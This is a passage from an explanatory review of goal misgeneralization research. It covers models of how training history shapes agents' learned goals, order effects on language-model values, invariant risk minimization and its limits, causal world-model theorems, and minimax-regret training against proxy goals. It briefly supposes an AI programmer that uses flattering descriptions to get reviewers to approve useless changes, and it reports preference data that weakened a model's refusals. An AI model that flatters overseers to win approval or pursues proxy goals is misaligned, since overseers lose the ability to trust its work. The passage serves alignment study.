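If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned little about the new goal's other feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Animals show something similar, called blocking, when they learn little about a new signal because a familiar one already predicts the reward. Some agents' scores didn't drop when the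 goal changed, because the new goal had a feature they were already pursuing.

This makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if they were trained on the cross second. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals shared no features.

### Simulating the training with ten numbers

Their model, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's weights with ten numbers *w*, called latents, which is also the total number of colours and shapes in the tests. A saliency matrix *S* turns these latents into a value for each feature, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape:

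*v* = φ · *Sw*.

Here φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the object's features. If two objects have values *v*<sub>a</sub> and *v*<sub>b</sub>, the predicted probability that the agent reaches the first one is

*e*<sup>*v*<sub>a</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*v*<sub>a</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*v*<sub>b</sub></sup> + 1),

where the 1 accounts for reaching neither, which has a value of zero.

For each training stage, the model simulates learning by gradient ascent on the latents. Without a distractor, it increases

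*J* = *p* + τ*h*(*p*),

where *p* is the probability of reaching the goal and *h*(*p*) is its entropy, which is largest when the outcome is a coin toss. Without the entropy term, the goal's value would grow forever. With it, the ascent stops when *v* = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so a trained goal ends up with a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching it.

Each step of the ascent moves the latents along a single direction, *S*<sup>T</sup>φ. That makes it possible to write down where a stage ends if it runs to convergence:

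*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> + [(1/τ − *v*<sub>old</sub>) / |*S*<sup>T</sup>φ|²] *S*<sup>T</sup>φ.

The latent settings that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, or a line if there are only two latents. The formula moves the latents to the nearest point on that hyperplane, and the next stage moves them from there to the nearest point on the next goal's hyperplane. Gradient descent also went to the nearest solution in the two-cue example, but it started from zero, whereas here the starting point depends on earlier training.

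Suppose only two features count, red and cross, and they don't affect each other. The entries of *S* are 1 for red and 2 for cross, τ is 1, and both latents start at zero. The value of red is then *w*<sub>1</sub>, the value of cross is 2*w*<sub>2</sub>, and a goal's total value has to reach 1. Training on a red cross moves the latents in the direction (1, 2) until they reach (0.2, 0.4). Red is then worth 0.2 and cross 0.8.

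If the agent now trains on a red diamond, which counts only as red, the value of red rises to 1 and the value of cross stays at 0.8. In the opposite order, training on the diamond raises the value of red to 1. The red cross is then already worth 1, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing about crosses. The last column shows how often each agent would choose a blue cross over a red ring when it reaches one of them.

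| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Chooses the blue cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 65% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1 | 0.8 | 45% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1 | 0 | 27% |

The matrix *SS*<sup>T</sup> measures how similar two objects are for learning. In this example, the red cross has a similarity of 5 with itself, 4 with a blue cross and 1 with a red ring. Dividing the 4 and the 1 by 5 gives the 0.8 and 0.2 in the first row. This is the same arithmetic as kernel regression, except that Brown and Young estimate the similarities from agents' behaviour.

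In the fitted matrix, the similarity of each feature with itself is 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and for plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. With the fitted matrix, the formula gives an agent trained only on a red cross an 87% preference for a blue cross over a red ring, which agrees with the real agent's strong preference for crosses. The formula is less accurate for the agent trained on a red diamond, because it gives red things and diamonds nearly equal value on average, while the real agent clearly favoured red.

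### How well the model fits

Brown and Young measured error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is zero for a perfect match. They compared their model with four variants and with a baseline that gave all three outcomes equal probability.

| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted to single-stage agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
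| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds values for pairs of features, but each feature learns separately | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| Each feature learns separately | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model that adds up feature values can have an error below 0.125, so latent policy gradients, when fitted to all agents, closes most of the gap between guessing and the best such model. Overfitting isn't a serious worry, because the error barely changed, at 0.153, when Brown and Young held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. When they fitted the model only to agents trained without distractors, its error on agents trained with distractors was 0.154.

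The last column of the table is the strongest evidence. The model's training data included no agents with two training stages, yet its error on them was half that of guessing. The column also isolates the effect of history. The full model, the one that ignores order and the one that uses only the last stage are identical for single-stage agents, so their errors on two-stage agents differ because they combine the stages differently. Using only the last stage clearly gives the worst predictions.

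Ignoring the order makes much less difference, only 0.002 when the models see all the agents and 0.017 in the transfer test. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully. Their choice of goals probably contributes to the small effect, because order matters most when the two goals share exactly one feature, and that is true of only 40 of the 96 two-stage histories without distractors.

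The model also predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, with 87.71% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.03% after Brown and Young rescaled the probabilities to exclude episodes in which the agent reached neither object. The lower figure is more relevant to goals because it isolates the agent's preference between the two objects. Both figures are for agents the model was fitted to.

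### What kind of prediction is this?

Brown and Young fitted the model's 57 parameters (55 in the saliency matrix, plus τ and the starting value of the latents) to about 82,000 measured choice distributions. The calculation doesn't explain why crosses matter more than diamonds, whereas the kernel theory of very wide networks would derive the similarities from the architecture. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks, so a different architecture would probably need a new matrix, which would require training and testing many agents.

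Brown and Young also gave the model a list of features, which was easy because they had built every object from a colour and a shape. In the yellow-line mazes, a list of only colours and shapes might have missed the colour grids that many agents relied on. The model could partly account for such effects through the entries that link different features, but it could not represent a goal that depends on something outside its list. It also assumes that feature values add up, which Brown and Young say may not hold for more complex goals.

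Their experiments used one random seed for each training history. They argue that the many related histories play a similar role to repeated seeds, which is reasonable for average patterns. But the experiments don't measure how much agents with the same history differ, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that they can differ a lot. A model that uses only the training history has to give all such agents the same prediction, so some of its remaining error may come from chance rather than from a flaw in the model.

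The amount of training is also fixed at 3 million steps per stage, and the model simulates each stage with 100 steps of gradient ascent. The model was not designed to predict how many levels with a displaced coin it would take to change a CoinRun agent's goal, and it has not been tested on questions like that.

Even with these limits, the model forecasts off-distribution behaviour. It predicts how agents with an unseen kind of history choose among objects that never appeared together in training, and a wrong prediction would have shown up in the error. Its success suggests that we can learn a lot from a few measurements about how a given kind of network generalizes its goals, even if no theory yet explains those measurements.

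Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took the opposite approach in its 2025 behavioural selection model. The model relies on a causal diagram, with no fitted parameters, for reasoning about which motivations would lead an AI to behave in ways that training reinforces. It applies to systems far more capable than maze agents, but it doesn't determine which of two goals an AI will learn if both produce the same behaviour in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model also leaves out how an AI's own reflection could change its motivations.

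### Does training order matter for language models?

Developers train language models in several stages, so persistent early goals could matter there too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, tend to answer differently. They varied the share of answers from each group in steps of 10 points. They first trained every model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained some models further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, or with both.

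How well a preference survived further training depended on the training method. Liu and colleagues took 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats relative to Republicans ranged from 0 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers removed the initial preference in every version. DPO on a balanced set left it nearly intact, and strongly partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to neutral. For some versions, no mixture of answers restored neutrality if training included GRPO. Brown and Young used the same algorithm in both stages, so their model cannot represent these differences between methods.

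Training history also mattered when the final preferences were similar. Liu and colleagues applied five interventions to the models, three while the models answered and two that changed their weights. Models that started out neutral and became Republican changed their answers more often under all five than models that had been Republican throughout. An agreement score therefore doesn't fully measure how firmly a model holds a preference.

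Order effects appear in other preferences as well. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models with DPO on helpfulness and harmlessness in both orders, and found that how much of the first preference survived depended on which training came second. Helpfulness training cut the earlier margin in favour of harmless answers by about 24%, while harmlessness training cut the earlier margin in favour of helpful answers by about 69%.

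A preference can also persist because later training does little to change it. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values and that preference optimization on widely used datasets barely changes them. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets express similar values, so they provide a weak signal. Preference optimization did override the earlier values on data built with a wider gap between the values in the two answers.

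Some of this history may go back to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's internal activity corresponding to character traits form early in this stage. Directions taken from pretraining still steered the model's behaviour after all its later training. A forecast that begins with fine-tuning would therefore need some measurement of the model before fine-tuning.

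### Forecasting from the training data

Two groups have tried to make such forecasts by running the existing model on the new training data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, studied datasets that seem harmless but give a model trained on them an unexpected preference, for example for pandas. Without changing any weights, they averaged the model's internal activity over the training examples and added a multiple of this average to its activity while it answered questions such as what its favourite animal is. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target.

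| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan had the right direction but was far too small, and the one for New York City had the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result as the forecast. A developer who hasn't yet fine-tuned the model may not know which multiple to use, so the method is more useful for flagging a possible preference than for predicting one.

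Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predicted what DPO would teach Llama-3.1-8B from Dolci, an open dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They looked for features that were more common in the preferred answers, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. Across the whole dataset, their predictions explained 90% of the variation in the model's actual changes after training. For changes tied to a particular kind of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, the predictions explained 58%.

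These figures describe prompts from the same dataset, so they don't measure off-distribution prediction. But the analysis also flagged many examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and Bhalla and colleagues predicted that DPO would weaken the model's refusals. The trained model scored lower than the starting model on a safety evaluation, as they expected. The prediction came from inspecting the data before training and depended on the dataset containing examples that favoured the unwanted behaviour. If the intended goal and the proxy call for the same answers throughout the data, comparing preferred with rejected answers cannot show which one the model will learn.

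## Do invariance and causal methods find the intended goal?

The last section covered attempts to predict which preference a given training method will produce. Another line of research changes the method so that training favours the intended cue even when another cue is easier to learn. It uses training data from several environments and assumes that a cue is more likely to be the intended one if its relation to the correct answer is the same in all of them.

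*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can do well by looking at the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country are in pastures and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass varies between countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not. Researchers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which discards the information about which links vary.

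### One stable cue and one unstable cue

An example from the same paper shows what the method is designed to find. The task is to predict *Y* from two inputs. *X*<sub>1</sub> causes *Y*, which equals *X*<sub>1</sub> plus random noise. *X*<sub>2</sub> is an effect of *Y* and equals *Y* plus noise with variance 1. Both *X*<sub>1</sub> and the noise in *Y* have variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the best weights in each environment.

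| Inputs used | Best weights when σ² = 10 | Best weights when σ² = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *X*<sub>1</sub> only | 1 | 1 |
| *X*<sub>2</sub> only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on *X*<sub>1</sub>, 0.91 on *X*<sub>2</sub> | 0.05 on *X*<sub>1</sub>, 0.95 on *X*<sub>2</sub> |

Only the rule that uses *X*<sub>1</sub> alone is the same in both. Ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the pooled data, puts a weight of about 0.94 on *X*<sub>2</sub> and 0.06 on *X*<sub>1</sub>, because this gives an average squared error of 0.94, compared with 15 for the stable rule. If someone holds *X*<sub>2</sub> at zero, the ordinary rule's error rises to about 28, while the stable rule's stays at 15. If someone sets *X*<sub>2</sub> to a million, the ordinary rule's prediction is off by more than 900,000.

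Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a model into a representation Φ, which decides what information to keep, and a classifier *w*, which turns that information into a prediction. If *R*<sub>*e*</sub> is the average loss in environment *e*, IRM chooses Φ and *w* to minimize

Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *R*<sub>*e*</sub>(*w* ∘ Φ), provided that *w* is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

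A representation that keeps *X*<sub>2</sub> breaks this condition, since the best weights differ between environments. Keeping only *X*<sub>1</sub> satisfies it, but keeping nothing does too, so the method also has to minimize the loss.

The exact problem is hard to solve, because checking the condition means solving another optimization problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty. Φ now produces the prediction itself, *w* is a single number fixed at 1, and training minimizes

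Σ<sub>*e*</sub> [*R*<sub>*e*</sub>(Φ) + λ (d*R*<sub>*e*</sub>(*w*Φ)/d*w*)²], with the derivative taken at *w* = 1.

The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions by a factor slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its training method, IRM, on coloured handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit was below 5, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so a model that read the digits perfectly would score 75%. Each image was red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. A model trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, so it had mostly learned colour. The IRM model scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in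 the test. A model that saw only grey images scored 73.0% in the test, so the IRM model came close to ignoring colour.

These figures make IRM look somewhat better than it is. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that IRM's settings were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, while those for ordinary training were not.

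### Combinations that only look stable

With too few environments, an unstable cue can satisfy IRM's condition by accident. Suppose good objects average 3 and 1 on two unstable features in one environment, and 1 and 3 in another. Bad objects have the negatives of these averages, and each feature has a standard deviation of 1 around its average. The sum of the two features averages 4 for good objects and −4 for bad ones in both environments, so it looks stable even though neither feature is. In a new environment where good objects average −2 on both features and bad objects average 2, a classifier that relies on the sum gets nearly everything wrong.

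IRM would also select the sum over a weaker cue that really is stable. A stable feature that averages 1 for good objects and −1 for bad ones, with the same spread, would classify about 84% of objects correctly, while the sum classifies 99.8% correctly in training.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this happens. In their model, stable features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while unstable features relate to it differently in different environments. If the observations depend linearly on these features, and under mild conditions, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only stable features when there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, the solution with the lowest loss always uses unstable features. In the example, a third environment would generally rule out the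 sum. The coloured digits had in effect one unstable feature and two training environments, which may be why two were enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more unstable features than environments.

IRM's problems get worse when the observations depend nonlinearly on the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that ignores the unstable features on inputs close to the training data and uses them everywhere else, with almost no IRM penalty. With 100 unstable features, for example, it can match the best stable classifier on all but about four in a million training inputs, yet it gets about 97% of inputs wrong in an environment where the unstable features point the other way. Variants of IRM that others had proposed by then fail in the same way.

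This proves that such a classifier satisfies the objective almost perfectly, but not that gradient descent would find it. Recognising whether an input is close to the training data is probably complicated to learn, so a bias toward simple functions might steer training away from this classifier. But then the inductive bias would decide how the network extends beyond the training data, which is the problem IRM was meant to avoid.

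### How the practical penalty accepts an unstable cue

Kamath and colleagues found that the practical version can fail in a way that adding environments does not necessarily fix. They reduced the coloured digits to two cues, each +1 or −1, that predict a label of +1 or −1. The stable cue matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. The unstable cue matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table shows the average label for two combinations of cues, and the output of the lowest-loss solution that satisfies the penalty exactly. For the other two combinations, the values are the same with the signs reversed.

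| Stable cue, unstable cue | Average label in first environment | Average label in second environment | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| +1, −1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The output is too high when the cues agree and too low when they disagree. These errors cancel exactly in both environments, so multiplying every output by a common factor wouldn't reduce the loss, and the penalty is zero. A truly stable predictor would ignore the unstable cue and output 0.8 in both rows.

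In a test environment where the unstable cue is right only 10% of the time, the penalized solution has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training, 0.18 for the truly stable predictor, and 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero. So the practical penalty made the model rely on the unstable cue more than ordinary training did. Adding any number of training environments doesn't change this solution as long as the unstable cue is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

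All three trained predictors follow the stable cue in their yes-or-no answers, so the damage here is to the model's confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training rather than worse. It still did clearly better than ordinary training on the original version of the task.

Limited data causes another problem because real samples never match exactly across environments, so usually only a constant predictor is perfectly stable. Kamath and colleagues replaced a stable error rate of 25% with rates of 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% in three environments, and made similarly small changes to the unstable cue. Strictly enforcing the stability condition then produced a model that always predicted zero.

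### Ordinary training under equal conditions

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalization, the task of training on several environments and predicting well in an unseen one. Each paper chose settings in its own way. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the IRM paper, built a common test called DomainBed. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all.

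Every method has settings, such as IRM's λ, that someone has to choose without seeing the test environment. The table gives the average accuracy in the unseen environment, in percent, for each of three ways of choosing these settings.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
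| Held-out images from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Holding out one training environment at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test environment itself | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ordinary training's average accuracy by more than one percentage point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. IRM had a large advantage on the coloured digits, but only when the researchers chose settings using the test environment, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't regard as a valid comparison. This is expected, because networks that use colour do better on held-out images from the training environments, so choosing settings by that score favours them.

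They leave open the possibility that the specialised methods can do better. They suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Augmentation can remove an unwanted cue directly if someone guesses what it is. For example, changing the colours at random makes colour useless as a cue.

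The selection problem is at least as serious for learned goals. To choose between two trained CoinRun agents, a developer would need levels with displaced coins, but could then train on those levels.

### Do the benchmarks test the right thing?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted their own datasets. One tests whether a network trained on photographs and other kinds of picture can classify cartoons, though in practice it would be easier to label some cartoons. In six of the seven datasets, the environments change how the images look but probably not which label is correct for a given image. Only the coloured digits contain a cue whose relation to the label changes, which is the situation IRM was designed for. A tie on the other six is therefore weak evidence about whether IRM can remove a misleading cue.

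*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues further that the procedure does not address the use of pretrained networks, evaluates on a single test environment and risks leaking information about the test data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reviews the benchmarks that followed, including one showing that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of changes. It also reports that on WILDS, a collection of ten real-world datasets with subjects such as satellite images and tissue samples, large gaps remain even for methods that do well on artificial tasks.

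Results on the coloured digits depend heavily on which environments the training set includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a setup where colour and label agree in two environments and their relation is reversed in a third. Standard methods do badly on the reversed environment when they haven't trained on it. Adding another training environment where colour and label agree to a different degree left a large performance gap between the worst environment and the typical one. Adding one where the relation is reversed made the gap much smaller.

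*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed record. Methods that remove misleading cues should work when the cue is simple and changes strongly between environments, like colour, and may fail when the changes are subtle and spread over many features, as in much of DomainBed. In the paper's test on coloured digits, with 500 training images, IRM scored 72% and ordinary training 69%. With 2,000 images, they scored 91% and 90%. Ordinary training scored only 17% in the original experiment, so the colour cue must have been much less misleading in this one. The differences between the methods are about as large as the variation across the five random seeds, so they are weak evidence about whether IRM helps.

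### When the proxy is stable too

IRM can reject a cue only if its relation to the label changes within the training data. If CoinRun's coin is always at the right, touching it coincides with reaching the end of the level. A researcher could sort the levels into environments by scenery, length or difficulty, but both cues would predict the reward perfectly in every environment. Both would therefore satisfy IRM's condition with the same loss, and the objective would not favour either. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning episodes could serve as environments, but that wouldn't help here, because a proxy that holds in every training episode is as invariant as the intended goal.

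Kamath and colleagues constructed an example in which IRM has to choose between two invariant cues. Each cue is −1, 0 or 1. Given either cue, the average label is 0.3 times that cue in every environment, but an invariant predictor can use only one of them. The loss from using the first cue is 0.47 everywhere. The loss from using the second is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies by environment between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second cue because its training loss is slightly lower. As θ approaches 1/3, the second cue is almost always 0, and the loss rises toward 0.5, the same as always predicting zero.

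They conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what we know about all the environments the model may meet, including unseen ones. They prove that even infinitely many training environments can be misleading if the way environments vary can change outside the training range. If the variation follows one smooth (analytic) formula throughout, almost any two environments are enough to identify the predictors that are stable everywhere, but the training data can't confirm that the variation follows such a formula.

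IRM is therefore suited to a slightly different problem from goal misgeneralization. In the coloured digits, colour predicted the labels better than shape did because a quarter of the labels were wrong. The skin-cancer classifier is similar, since its data also favoured the unintended cue, the ink marks. Another similar case might be an AI programmer whose reviewers sometimes approve useless changes because of a flattering description. If flattery worked better on some reviewers than on others, an invariance method might learn to discount it. In goal misgeneralization, the training signal is correct, so the intended policy already gets as much reward as any other. Where the data do separate the two goals, ordinary training may need little help, as the results for CoinRun agents trained with a few displaced coins suggest.

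### What an agent must know to adapt

Causal methods add information that the training data lack. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents a training method that uses a diagram of which variables influence which, and of which influences may differ in the new environment. Given a correct diagram, the method can find the theoretically best classifier for the new environment. For the coloured digits, the diagram shows that the process assigning colours may change. For CoinRun, someone would have to specify that the coin's position may change, and anyone who thought of that could also vary its position in training.

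Another kind of result concerns what an agent must have learned if it adapts well. A causal model describes which variables influence which and how strongly, so it predicts the effect of intervening to change one of them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision knowing how its environment has been altered. They assume its regret is low, meaning it does nearly as well as possible, after every alteration in a large set. They prove that an observer could reconstruct the environment's causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The reconstruction is exact if the regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

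The proof works by finding the point at which an agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a light will be on, and wins if it is right. We tell it that someone will turn the light off with probability *q*, and otherwise leave it alone. If the agent bets on "on" until *q* reaches 0.375 and on "off" after that, it must be treating the light as on 80% of the time when nobody interferes, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. We can repeat the test with a nearby switch held up, and again with it held down. If the agent changes its bet at a different value of *q* in each case, its decisions show that the switch affects the light. Richens and Everitt combine such interventions to recover the whole model, including variables that the agent doesn't observe.

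The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and bets. It therefore doesn't cover games like CoinRun, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) continues that work.

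The theorem also shows why adapting can be impossible. If an agent must learn the causal structure to do well after a change, its training has to contain enough information to identify that structure. Data in which two variables always move together, like touching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun, usually can't show which one causes a third variable.

### The same knowledge serves any goal

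Richens and Everitt's theorems assume that the agent's objective is known, and they exclude changes to it. Their premise is that the agent does well by that objective after many changes to its environment. For an agent scored on getting coins, this means that it still gets coins after someone moves them, which a theory of learned goals would have to predict. The theorems take that behaviour as given and derive the agent's causal knowledge from it, so they don't show that an agent that understands causes is less likely to pursue a proxy.

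Knowing the causal structure doesn't determine which goal an agent pursues. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any objective defined on the same variables. An agent with an accurate model of CoinRun could use it to get the coin, reach the wall or avoid both.

The betting example shows the same thing. An agent that wanted to lose its bets would also switch at 0.375, but from "off" to "on". We can infer what the agent knows about the light from the point at which it switches, and what it wants from the direction. Better knowledge would make either agent better at getting the result it prefers.

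*General agents contain world models* compares this result with two older problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, with the ambiguities described earlier. The new theorem recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. Because the goal is an input, the theorem can't be used to discover it.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds, from its behaviour alone, on what it will do in environments where nobody has observed it. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on predicting such agents from behavioural data. A CoinRun agent may not meet the world-model assumption, because it could be following rules of thumb without modelling the level. Where the assumption does hold,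 a more precise forecast than the bounds allow requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how training shaped the agent.

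## Can training guarantee the intended goal without a prediction?

Predicting a learned goal requires knowing how training chooses among policies that score equally well. A developer could avoid this problem with a training objective that no policy pursuing a proxy goal can meet. How training chooses would then matter much less, because any policy that met the objective would behave as intended. Invariance methods have a similar aim but search for stable cues in environments the developer already has. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* instead uses a second program to search for the environments where the agent does worst.

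### Average return and worst-case regret

A level θ is one possible environment, such as a maze with a particular layout and cheese location. The expected return *V*(π; θ) is the average total reward that policy π earns in that level, with later rewards counting for less. Standard reinforcement learning is designed to find a policy with maximum expected value, the highest return averaged over a fixed training distribution of levels.

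Regret, which the cheese experiments used in place of a loss, can then be written for a single level:

*G*(π; θ) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ).

Training with minimax expected regret aims to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. This amounts to a game in which an adversary looks at the agent's policy and then picks the levels where the agent has the most regret.

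Real training never optimizes an objective perfectly, so the researchers assume that it produces some policy within ε of the optimum, and they don't model which one. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and call the share of training levels that distinguish the goals α. They prove that if α is at most ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return and still pursues the proxy goal in every level. If a share β of deployment levels distinguish the goals, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than *C* in each, this policy loses more than β*C* on average.

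Every policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum also comes within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of levels. A policy that can see which level it is in can act optimally in all of them, so the minimax regret is zero and a policy within ε of it has worst-case regret of at most ε. Its regret in deployment can't be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment levels. Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of optimal on every possible mixture is an approximate minimax policy.

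### One level in a hundred

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and in one of 100 other squares, chosen at random, in the remaining 1%. Reaching it earns a reward of 1, regardless of the time taken.

| Policy | Average return in training | Largest regret | Return when the cheese is never in the corner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
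| Goes to the cheese, except in one of the 100 squares | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.99 |

If ε is 0.02, all three policies are close enough to the best average return, so training could produce any of them. Only the first is also close enough to the smallest worst-case regret. The third fails the minimax objective because of a single blind spot, which barely lowers its average return but gives the adversary a level with a regret of 1.

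Raising α to 5% rules out the corner policy, whose average return falls to 0.95. But a policy that goes to the corner in 40% of the distinguishing levels still averages 0.98. In general, a policy within ε of the best average can lose up to ε/α on the distinguishing levels, so ordinary training gives a strong guarantee only when α is much larger than ε. Among the permitted policies, the one that training returns still depends on the inductive bias.

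An adversary that minimized the agent's return would choose mazes where walls block the way to the cheese, and the agent would learn nothing from them. When the researchers tried this in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the adversary's levels were unsolvable for most values of α, and the agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Regret is zero in an unsolvable level, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids such levels.

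The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell which level it is in. Suppose two levels look the same, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the agent can open only one door. Every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. The objective then doesn't reward reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels, so a policy could lose that much by pursuing a proxy in levels it can identify. The researchers suggest that a refinement of minimax regret, which Beukman and colleagues published in 2024, could address this.

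### Training against an adversary

The researchers trained agents in three kinds of 13-by-13 maze: Cheese in the Corner, a version of Keys and Chests, and Cheese on a Dish, in which the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese. They tried values of α from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0 and 100%.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the proxy goal until α reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. So the large difference that 2% made in CoinRun doesn't carry over to every environment.

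They compared this with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL also randomly changes the levels it trains on and can keep the altered versions. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of these methods produced agents that sought the cheese when α was 1%, and some versions did so at lower values. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact regret calculated by solving each maze, was robust in all three environments at every positive α, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000.

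Another experiment tested how much the inductive bias still mattered. The network received the cheese's position in one grid of numbers and the dish's position in several identical grids. In the two-cue model, repeating a cue in six inputs has the same effect on gradient descent as multiplying its scale by √6, or about 2.4. When the dish had only one grid, all the methods were fairly robust. Adding grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish, while the regret-based methods did about as well as before. This is good evidence that the right training objective can overcome a bias that would otherwise determine the goal.

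### Where the methods fell short

None of the practical methods always reached the minimax solution. When the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in a single maze, some agents failed when it was in particular spots. ACCEL with exact regret failed only when α was 0, but every other method had a threshold of α below which its agents pursued the proxy. The adversary can't replay a level it has never found, and in the main experiments ACCEL's changes moved walls and the mouse but never the cheese. When the researchers allowed changes that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL produced agents that sought the cheese even when α was 0.

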